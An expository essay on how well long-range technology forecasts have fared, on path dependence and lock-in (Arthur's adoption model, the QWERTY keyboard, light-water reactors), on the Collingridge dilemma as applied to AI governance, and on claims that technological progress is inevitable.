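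Military forecasters seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1. A technology counted if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

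Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule that also tested the date. If someone made a forecast in year *m* for year *f*, and the event happened in year *a*, the forecast succeeded only if

|a − f| ≤ 0.3 × (f − m)

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, applied the same rule to 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000, which also covered population, energy and the economy. The team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435 of them.

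| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 on technology | Happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Happened close to the date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Happened close to the date | 35% |

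These percentages measure different skills. If an army already had a weapon in 2005, Kott and Perconti's rule counted a forecast of it for 2020 as correct, but under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the forecast could have been wrong because the weapon arrived much too early. The stricter rule also gets easier to meet as the forecast gets longer, because it allows nine years of error on a thirty-year forecast and only three on a ten-year one. This may help to explain why Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer range. It also makes the result of Fye and colleagues more striking, since the success rate they found fell from 38 or 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years to 14 per cent for longer ones.

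The studies' results are more consistent on which technologies are predictable. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributes the accuracy of the computing forecasts to trends that were already steady in 1967, when computing power was rising and its cost was falling, so forecasters could extend them. Yet email became the main use of a computer network without being planned, even though computing was the field where people best predicted what machines would be able to do.

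### Vague wording and easy forecasts

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked, and it was slightly too high. Muehlhauser (2019) gives both examples in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concludes that we can learn surprisingly little from the historical record. Mullins's researchers came across another forecast from 1964, which predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. American soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers assumed they were misreading it.

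When a prediction is vaguely worded, its score depends heavily on who judges it. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein predicted space travel in much less than fifty years. A reviewer marked this wrong, taking it to mean travel for the masses, and a reader of Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) objected. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. The programmer Dan Luu checked a published list of them and got 7 per cent. In a separate exercise that Slashdot reported, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 and rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent false. These assessments used different sets of predictions, so differences between judges don't explain the whole gap.

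Forecasters can also score well by predicting what everybody expects. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, largely because Caplan takes the cautious side of other people's rash bets. Researchers' choices also affect the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague, and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. Their list includes one forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and another that no such guns would be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, so at least one had to be wrong.

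How accurate past forecasts appear depends on whose forecasts are checked. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had done badly. He then added people remembered for being right, who naturally did better. Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by commissioning a review of Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, science fiction writers whose fame did not depend on accurate predictions, and thought their record fine. Memory distorts the record of early AI in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that people exaggerate the optimism of the 1950s because they remember a few prominent enthusiasts and forget more cautious researchers such as Claude Shannon.

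A score means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Mullins assumed that predicted dates and actual events were spread evenly over several decades, and calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser does not find this convincing. Nobody can say, for example, what the odds were in 1967 that people would hibernate by 2000.

### Whether, when and what for

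A forecaster may predict that a capability will arrive, when it will arrive, or what people will do with it. Mullins's figures separate the first two. With 12 extreme cases removed, 236 of 423 predicted events had happened at some point, but only 152 had happened close enough to the predicted date. About a third of the forecasts that came true therefore had the wrong date, and those dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

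Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. More data does not always improve predictions of timing. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models that estimated the chance of an advance in each capability in each year from 2005 to 2023. A model with four measures of past advances did better in most years than one that added twenty indicators about products. The larger model also overestimated the chance of an advance when it gave high probabilities.

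The evidence suggests that uses and effects are the hardest to predict, but fewer studies have tested this. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself, and specialists did no better in their own fields than others did. Woudhuysen, in *Back to the future again*, reports a similarly poor record for business forecasts. Steven Schnaars, who wrote a book on failed market forecasts, estimated that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets appear.

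A forecaster can correctly predict a capability and still be wrong about whether people will want it. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted that the automated grocery stores in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had become technically feasible, but people did not want them. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored adoption, because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and war as well as engineering. Their high average is therefore evidence that people can foresee capabilities, but not that they can foresee uses. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

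### Poor first versions

People may misjudge uses partly because the first version of a technology is usually bad. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) lists this among four patterns that the research group AI Impacts noticed while studying sudden leaps in technology. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a few sentences and failed after three weeks. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Edison's tinfoil, which lasted for 50 to 100 playings at most, also fits the pattern.

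Improvement tends to speed up after a breakthrough. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one, as other bright lamps did before the laser. He found too that experts disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

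Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically and put the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50 per cent. The technologies were also not a random sample, because members of the public proposed many of them as possible sudden leaps and the researchers favoured those with a clear measure of progress. Computer chips are an exception to the second pattern, since they improved at a very steady rate through several changes of technology.

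The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern that the first version of a technology has little practical use. Its designers had very little uranium and plutonium, and they needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without those pressures they would probably have first built a device that was useless as a weapon.

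## Why control gets harder as a technology spreads

The first version of a technology is usually poor, but people may keep using parts of it for a very long time. The letters on a laptop keyboard follow nearly the same order as on a typewriter that Remington, an American arms maker, began producing in 1873. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or chance ones. It can lead to lock-in, where people keep using a technology because switching would take too much money or effort, even if an alternative might be better.

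Lock-in is most likely when a technology has increasing returns, meaning it becomes cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. Aircraft makers learn how to build better planes from the ones already in service. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power tends to get more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first.

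### Arthur's model

Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that economists generally believed markets chose the best technology. The economist Brian Arthur showed that under increasing returns they might not. He worked out a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the well-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

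Arthur's simplest example is an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, the others find it safer to keep left too, and soon everybody does. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road may give one side its early lead.

In the full model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment. Here is an example with made-up payoffs, where *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B:

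| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $195 + $10*a* | $100 + $10*b* |
| Type S | $100 + $10*a* | $195 + $10*b* |

When *a* and *b* are equal, everyone picks their favourite, which is worth $95 more to them. If A leads by nine, an S adopter would gain $90 by joining the majority but lose $95 by giving up B, so still picks B. At a lead of ten, the gain is $100, and the S adopter picks A. R adopters already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. Likewise, B wins permanently once it leads by ten.

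Between those two thresholds, A's lead goes up by one when an R arrives and down by one when an S arrives, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. Let P(x) be the chance that A eventually wins when it leads by x. The next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so P(x) is the average of P(x + 1) and P(x − 1). That makes it a straight line from 0 at a lead of −10 to 1 at a lead of +10:

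P(x) = (x + 10) / 20

Sigman (2009) gives the equivalent formula for a gambler in a fair game. From a tie, each technology wins half the time. When A leads by x, lock-in takes an average of (10 + x)(10 − x) further adoptions. From a tie, that average is 100, although lock-in can happen after only ten. If something pushes A to an early lead of five, its chance of winning rises to 15/20, or 75 per cent.

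Chance matters less when more people prefer one technology from the start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, gives a formula for this case. If 55 per cent of new adopters prefer A, and A and B start with the same number of users, A wins about 88 per cent of the time. B wins the other 12 per cent, even though most people prefer A.

The price of changing course also rises in the model. Suppose a government wants B to win and pays each person who would have chosen A just enough to choose B instead, until B is ten ahead.

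| A's lead when the government acts | A's chance of winning without action | Average cost of making B win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $250 |
| 5 | 75% | $560 |
| 10 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 100 | 100% | $51,000 |

At a lead of 100, even an S adopter does $905 better with A, so a $900 subsidy would not change anyone's choice. Each further doubling of the lead roughly quadruples the cost. Arthur therefore thought that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the outset. He also warned that governments may struggle to tell which technology will be better in the long run, and that exploring many is expensive.

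A market can lock in to the worse technology even without bad luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, technology A pays each adopter $100 plus $10 for each earlier adopter, and technology B pays $90 plus $20 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A for the extra $10. That makes A more attractive to the second person, and so on, so nobody ever chooses B. But if everyone had chosen B, each person from the third onwards would have been better off.

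A company that owned B could prevent this by paying its first customer a little over $10. Arthur left out such tactics by assuming that nobody owned either technology. He also assumed that adopters could not wait and did not look ahead. He expected lock-in to remain likely even if they did look ahead, because people would rush to whichever technology they thought others would choose. But if the benefits of adoption eventually level off, both technologies can survive.

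### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a machine whose type bars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the printing. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the typist might discover only later that the machine had been stamping the same letter repeatedly. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys, originally in alphabetical order, to reduce the jams. Remington's mechanics then made some final changes, including putting the R in the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, without leaving that row.

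At the beginning of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 typewriters with Sholes's layout. Rivals soon built typewriters that had no type bars and so did not need that layout. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, has the letters to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

David thought that touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its first users developed it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made the next one more likely. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

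In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor in Seattle, patented a keyboard layout that was supposed to be much faster. The US Navy tested it during the Second World War, and the reported gain in output was about 74 per cent (Library of Congress, 2023). According to David, the experiments showed that a typist's extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Almost nobody switched, and David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong keyboard.

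The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject most of this in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a popular version of a paper they published in 1990. They eventually found a copy of the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse that was the headquarters of a group promoting Dvorak's keyboard. In the Navy experiment, 14 typists practised on the Dvorak layout for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 practised on QWERTY and went from 29 to about 37.

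But the experimenters had measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut that group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, owned the patent, and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

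A better-controlled test followed in 1956, when the federal government was considering a switch to Dvorak keyboards. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further practice alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY.

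Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. Popular histories say that it won a contest in Cincinnati in 1888 because Frank McGurrin, who used a Remington, was the only touch typist in the world. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 reported many such contests. In one demonstration, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard, and a colleague typed 129 words a minute blindfolded, also on a Caligraph.

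The rebuttal discredits the Navy evidence, but Strong's test does not prove that QWERTY is as good for someone learning to type. Strong studied experienced typists, whose old habits would have interfered with learning a new layout. Lock-in predicts that switching would not be worthwhile for them even if beginners were better off with Dvorak. Researchers have never agreed on the size of any advantage. In a 1980 review, the computer scientist Hisao Yamada put it at 15 to 20 per cent in short timed tests, while Liebowitz and Margolis cite IBM researchers who found no realistically significant advantage in any alternative to QWERTY.

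QWERTY is a good example of path dependence, since nobody designing a computer keyboard from scratch would need to stop type bars jamming. It is less convincing as an example of a costly mistake, because computer users can now change the layout in a few seconds and hardly any do. Neil Kay's *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. David's broader reply to the critics, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that they had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy.

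### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more important case, because reactors are expensive and last for decades. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Other designs use graphite or heavy water as the moderator, and gas, heavy water or another fluid as the coolant.

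Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. But the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water for long periods. What is Nuclear?'s *Nuclear Reactor Development History* explains that neutrons travel only about a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor could be small enough for a submarine. Naval engineers also knew how to handle water. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, built a full-scale prototype without first trying a cheaper pilot model. He then oversaw the civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which also used pressurised water and took less than five years to build, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

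Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this head start decided the civilian market. The Navy had paid for years of development, so light water was well advanced when electricity companies began to buy reactors. By the time other designs were ready, light water was too entrenched to displace, even though, according to Cowan, people considered it inferior. Electricity companies had also bought many reactors before they had much experience running commercial plants. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that 22 reactors were operating in the United States in 1970 and more than 50 others were under construction.

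It is not clear that light water reactors beat a better design. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that light water had outperformed its rivals in the government's experimental and demonstration programmes. Some of the other designs proved too difficult, less safe or uneconomic. But the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, had narrowed the field before the designs could compete commercially, and engineers successfully demonstrated reactors cooled by helium and by liquid metal.

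Britain and Canada offer a rough comparison. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades before choosing a pressurised-water design, a type of light-water reactor, for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors. Britain may have switched because light water was better all along, or because it had become better after the rest of the world spent thirty years improving it. Arthur's model allows for both explanations, since a technology's quality depends partly on how many people have used it.

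The model also fits less well because Arthur's adopters are numerous and independent and arrive in an order decided by chance, whereas in the nuclear case a few officials made deliberate decisions. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* puts much of the blame for the loss of alternatives on one of them, Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who ran reactor development at the commission. Shaw concentrated the civilian research programme on a single advanced design, the liquid-metal fast breeder. Rickover steered the design of submarine reactors very successfully, and most of the world's nuclear power stations have designs derived from them, although the Navy had chosen water cooling to suit a submarine.

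### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The argument has four premises:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it easily.
2. At that stage they cannot foresee its important harmful effects.
3. They discover those effects only when many people are using it.
4. By then other machines, skills, businesses and laws depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

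People can therefore control a technology best when they know least about what needs controlling. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Arthur's model gives one reason to believe that change becomes more expensive, and it also shows why the harm may appear too late. In the example above, the market locks in after an average of 100 adoptions. If a technology injures one user in a thousand, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of the first 100 users will be injured. The dilemma disappears, however, if people learn enough before change becomes too expensive, so it matters how long the harm takes to appear and how long the market takes to lock in.

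Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and recommended making decisions that could be corrected if they proved wrong. He advised choosing options whose mistakes show up early, do little damage and can be reversed quickly, and keeping several technologies in use so that no single one becomes indispensable. For example, an electricity company that expects demand to grow could order one huge power station that takes ten years to build or a series of small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing in the third year, a company building small stations can stop ordering them, while one that chose the huge station is left with it unfinished.

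This flexibility has drawbacks. The small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and users of a divided technology lose some of the benefits of sharing one. In the example with made-up payoffs, 100 adopters, half of each type, would receive $64,250 in total if they all chose A, but $44,000 if something kept them evenly divided. That is nearly a third less, even though everyone would have their favourite. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid depending on a technology that could prove disastrous, but probably not to avoid a slightly awkward keyboard.

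### Objections to the dilemma

People sometimes know a good deal about a technology's dangers early on, as they did with leaded petrol. Calling such a case a Collingridge dilemma can excuse people who ignored a warning.

Early action can also go wrong. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) says that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions introduced in 2001. He also mentions an American computer-crime law of the 1980s that, read literally, allowed people to be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. Laws can be as hard to change as machines, so a hasty rule may also create lock-in.

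Late change is sometimes easier than the dilemma suggests. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges (distances between the rails). The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains from having the same gauge as its neighbours. No company therefore wanted to change alone, but in 1886 Southern railways agreed on a date and converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one Sunday in September 1967.

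Both changes took long preparation and a lot of money. They were possible because everyone moved together. Arthur's adopters could not do this because they arrived one by one. A good substitute can also help, as it did when manufacturers gave up CFCs. How hard it is to make a late change therefore depends on how many users there are, whether somebody can coordinate them, and what they can switch to.

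Audley Genus and Andy Stirling raise a different objection in *Collingridge and the Dilemma of Control* (2018). They value Collingridge's emphasis on flexibility but think he paid too little attention to power. A technology may become entrenched because the companies and officials who benefit from it work to keep it, while the people it harms have little influence. More time or information would not correct that imbalance. Genus and Stirling want those who promote a technology to answer publicly for their choices. The light-water reactor supports their view to some extent, since a government agency decided which designs would reach the market.

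### Applying the dilemma to AI

Some parts of AI are much easier to change than a railway or a reactor. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user in a day. The things around the model are harder to change. Businesses reorganise their work to fit it, programmers learn how it behaves, and researchers favour designs that suit the chips they already have, a tendency known as the hardware lottery. Companies that have committed enormous sums to data centres also have a strong reason to keep using them.

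*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that early decisions about AI may have lasting effects on later models. Developers choose what text to train on, which instructions a model should prioritize and which subjects it should refuse to discuss, and they may carry these choices into the next version. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how long such effects last. Developers also retrain their models often, and can choose differently each time.

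Collingridge's remedy calls for technology that is both easy to reverse and diverse. These aims conflict when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the company keeps the weights private, it can withdraw or correct a dangerous model. Once it has published them, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot get them back. But publication also allows many groups to build their own versions, so users depend less on a few suppliers.

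The European Union's AI Act is one attempt to act early without fixing everything in advance. Eguiluz and colleagues defend it as an answer to the dilemma because it puts stricter requirements on riskier uses, such as those in hiring and health care, and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under official supervision. Officials can stop a trial if they see serious dangers to health, safety or people's rights. As originally adopted, the law required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026.

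Sandboxes should help officials find faults in a particular product while it is still cheap to fix. They are less likely to reveal harms that appear only when millions of people use similar products, so governments also need ways to intervene after a technology has spread. Eguiluz and colleagues describe one such intervention. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system that public authorities had used to look for welfare fraud, because it was opaque and disproportionately affected poor neighbourhoods.

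Timing is also central to *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses the dilemma to consider when governments should regulate AI. In his review of the book, Chesterman finds more than 400 uses of "we" and asks who "we" are. A few private companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. Governments control markets, infrastructure and essential supplies, and have legal power over the companies. Chesterman doubts that either group has enough incentive to use its power for a common purpose. International agreement is also limited. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven important initiatives on governing AI and found that only seven countries had joined all of them, while about a hundred had joined none.

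## The argument that technology follows a fixed path

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that in the long run nobody can control AI, contrary to what people assume when they ask who should. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate every job. They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least approximately. In their view, people will invent much the same things in much the same order whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

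Their case rests on four claims about the past:

1. Several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time.
2. Civilisations that have no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.
3. Inventions appear soon after the things they depend on become available.
4. People do not manage to give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

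If inventions arrive when their ingredients are ready, no single inventor or government has much effect on their order. Laws can only slow a technology down if nobody can refuse the decisive advantage it offers. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may delay or regulate a technology, but not that they can prevent a powerful one. They apply this to AI that replaces workers completely, which they argue can increase output more than better tools for workers can. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that such AI is bound to come, and that people can only bring it about sooner or wait for others to build it.

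### One invention, several inventors

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a very similar device. Ten years later Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to make the world's aluminium. Historians call such cases multiple discoveries. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them, including calculus, oxygen and natural selection. They also listed the discovery of sunspots, which they credited to four astronomers in 1611.

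Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem. He added that people had been independently rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder claim of 1961, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". One piece of evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

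A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that also count the discoveries only one person or team made. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent. Records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 give a similar figure, 2.9 per cent. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of American patents.

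These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is *p* each year, the chance that somebody makes it within *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per year | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 3% | 46% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Clancy uses 10 per cent as an illustrative figure for an important discovery, because important problems attract more people. The figures for a century are less reliable because they are based on a constant yearly chance.

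Major inventions seem to have more inventors than ordinary ones. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that more than one person or team had described, attempted or made 105 of them. In 72 cases, at least two people or teams succeeded or came close. Clancy concludes that the main advances in human knowledge were fairly sure to happen, but that the smaller ones could easily have been different.

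Twentieth-century conflicts also suggest that researchers' work diverges when they cannot easily read one another's papers. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to reach enemy countries. Clancy describes a study of the titles of scientific papers that found scientists on opposite sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war went on. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had asked everyone in America who might help about a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years. When contact became easier, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

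This counts against the view that researchers must find the same things in the same order. But science continued on both sides after they stopped receiving each other's papers, and the most important results may have been the ones that both found.

### What counts as the same invention

The number of multiple inventions depends heavily on how broadly people define an invention. Ogburn and Thomas credited the phonograph to Edison, Charles Cros and, with a question mark, Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville. Only Edison had a machine that could record sound and play it back. Cros had only described a machine in writing, and Scott had built one that drew sound waves as a line but could not play them back.

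Potter counted a written description as an invention if the mechanism could plausibly have worked, so the transistor counts as a multiple invention. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a similar device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Laboratories did, but he probably never built it and almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Counting descriptions is a reasonable way to find out whether others would have had the idea, but it is less useful for finding out when people would have had transistors.

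Whether the light bulb looks inevitable also depends on how it is defined. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. The invention looks unavoidable if any glowing wire in a glass container counts, but far fewer people invented a bulb that was cheap and lasted long enough to light a house. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that lists of multiples treat different inventions as one because they belong to the same general category. Even in science, where two teams may publish side by side, the discoveries can differ. Michaël Bikard, who has identified thousands of pairs of papers reporting the same discovery, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these twins are "more identical than others".

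A broad category such as "the steam engine" can also hide choices about design. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) argues that two or more teams produced almost every major invention at nearly the same time, and that many people were working on steam engines when James Watt patented one. But Watt's patent was so broad that rivals looked for a different approach, and Lemley credits one of their designs with making steam engines practical. Somebody would have built a good steam engine without Watt, but patent law influenced which kind people built.

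### The wheel in Mesoamerica

Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. They also say that distant civilisations independently developed the wheel. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, disputes the wheel example in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, which compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born.

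Before the Spanish arrived, people in Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and Central America, made small wheeled figures, probably toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The idea of the wheel is unlikely to have crossed the ocean, so people seem to have invented it at least twice, which supports Barnett and colleagues' case.

The missing carts are harder to interpret. A common explanation is that Mesoamericans had no oxen or horses to pull them. If so, practical conditions explain why carts appeared in one place and not in another. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, since porters already carried heavy goods. Mesoamericans also had suitable roads. One Maya causeway at Cobá was raised above the ground, surfaced with lime cement and more than 60 miles long. Drago adds that the Inca had llamas but used them only to carry loads. That is weaker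 evidence, because the Inca lived thousands of miles from the people who made the wheeled figures, and their mountain roads often had steps. The lack of a potter's wheel is a better objection to the practical explanation, since a potter needs neither an animal nor a road.

Mesoamerica is good evidence that people can understand a useful principle for centuries without applying it widely. But nobody knows of a decision there to do without carts, so the case does not show that people deliberately controlled technology. Mesoamericans might have built carts eventually, since Europeans had used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe in the Middle Ages. The Spanish conquest ended Mesoamerica's independent development in the 1520s.

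Counting the civilisations that had a technology also overstates how many invented it independently. Europe's gunpowder, for example, probably came from China. Similar solutions can also differ in design. Barnett and colleagues compare technology to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. In a human eye, however, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells, while in an octopus's they run behind, so the octopus has no blind spot.

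### Inventions that came late

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. As evidence, they use the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue to estimate when enough computing power existed to train OpenAI's AI model GPT-4. They put the date at around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Other technologies took much longer. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and Drago notes that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. A more recent case is the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and was a forerunner of the laser. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says the necessary science and technology had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that such long waits are common.

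Yet the maser was also a multiple invention. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov worked on the same idea in the Soviet Union and shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with Townes. Two groups can therefore reach an invention at about the same time even when it is decades late. A plausible explanation for the delay is that physicists first needed experience with microwaves, which many gained by working on radar during the Second World War. But if people can add a prerequisite whenever an invention comes late, no delay can count against the theory. A fair test would list the prerequisites before measuring how long the invention took to appear once they were met.

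### Can anyone refuse a decisive advantage?

Governments have often failed to contain useful technologies. Barnett and colleagues describe how Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism, and how smugglers got around Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within about five years.

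All three governments were trying to stop others from using something that already existed. Britain did not want to give up its own machines. These cases are good evidence that copying is hard to prevent, but little evidence about whether people can agree not to develop something. Nuclear weapons are a more relevant case. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread, although others abandoned their own programmes.

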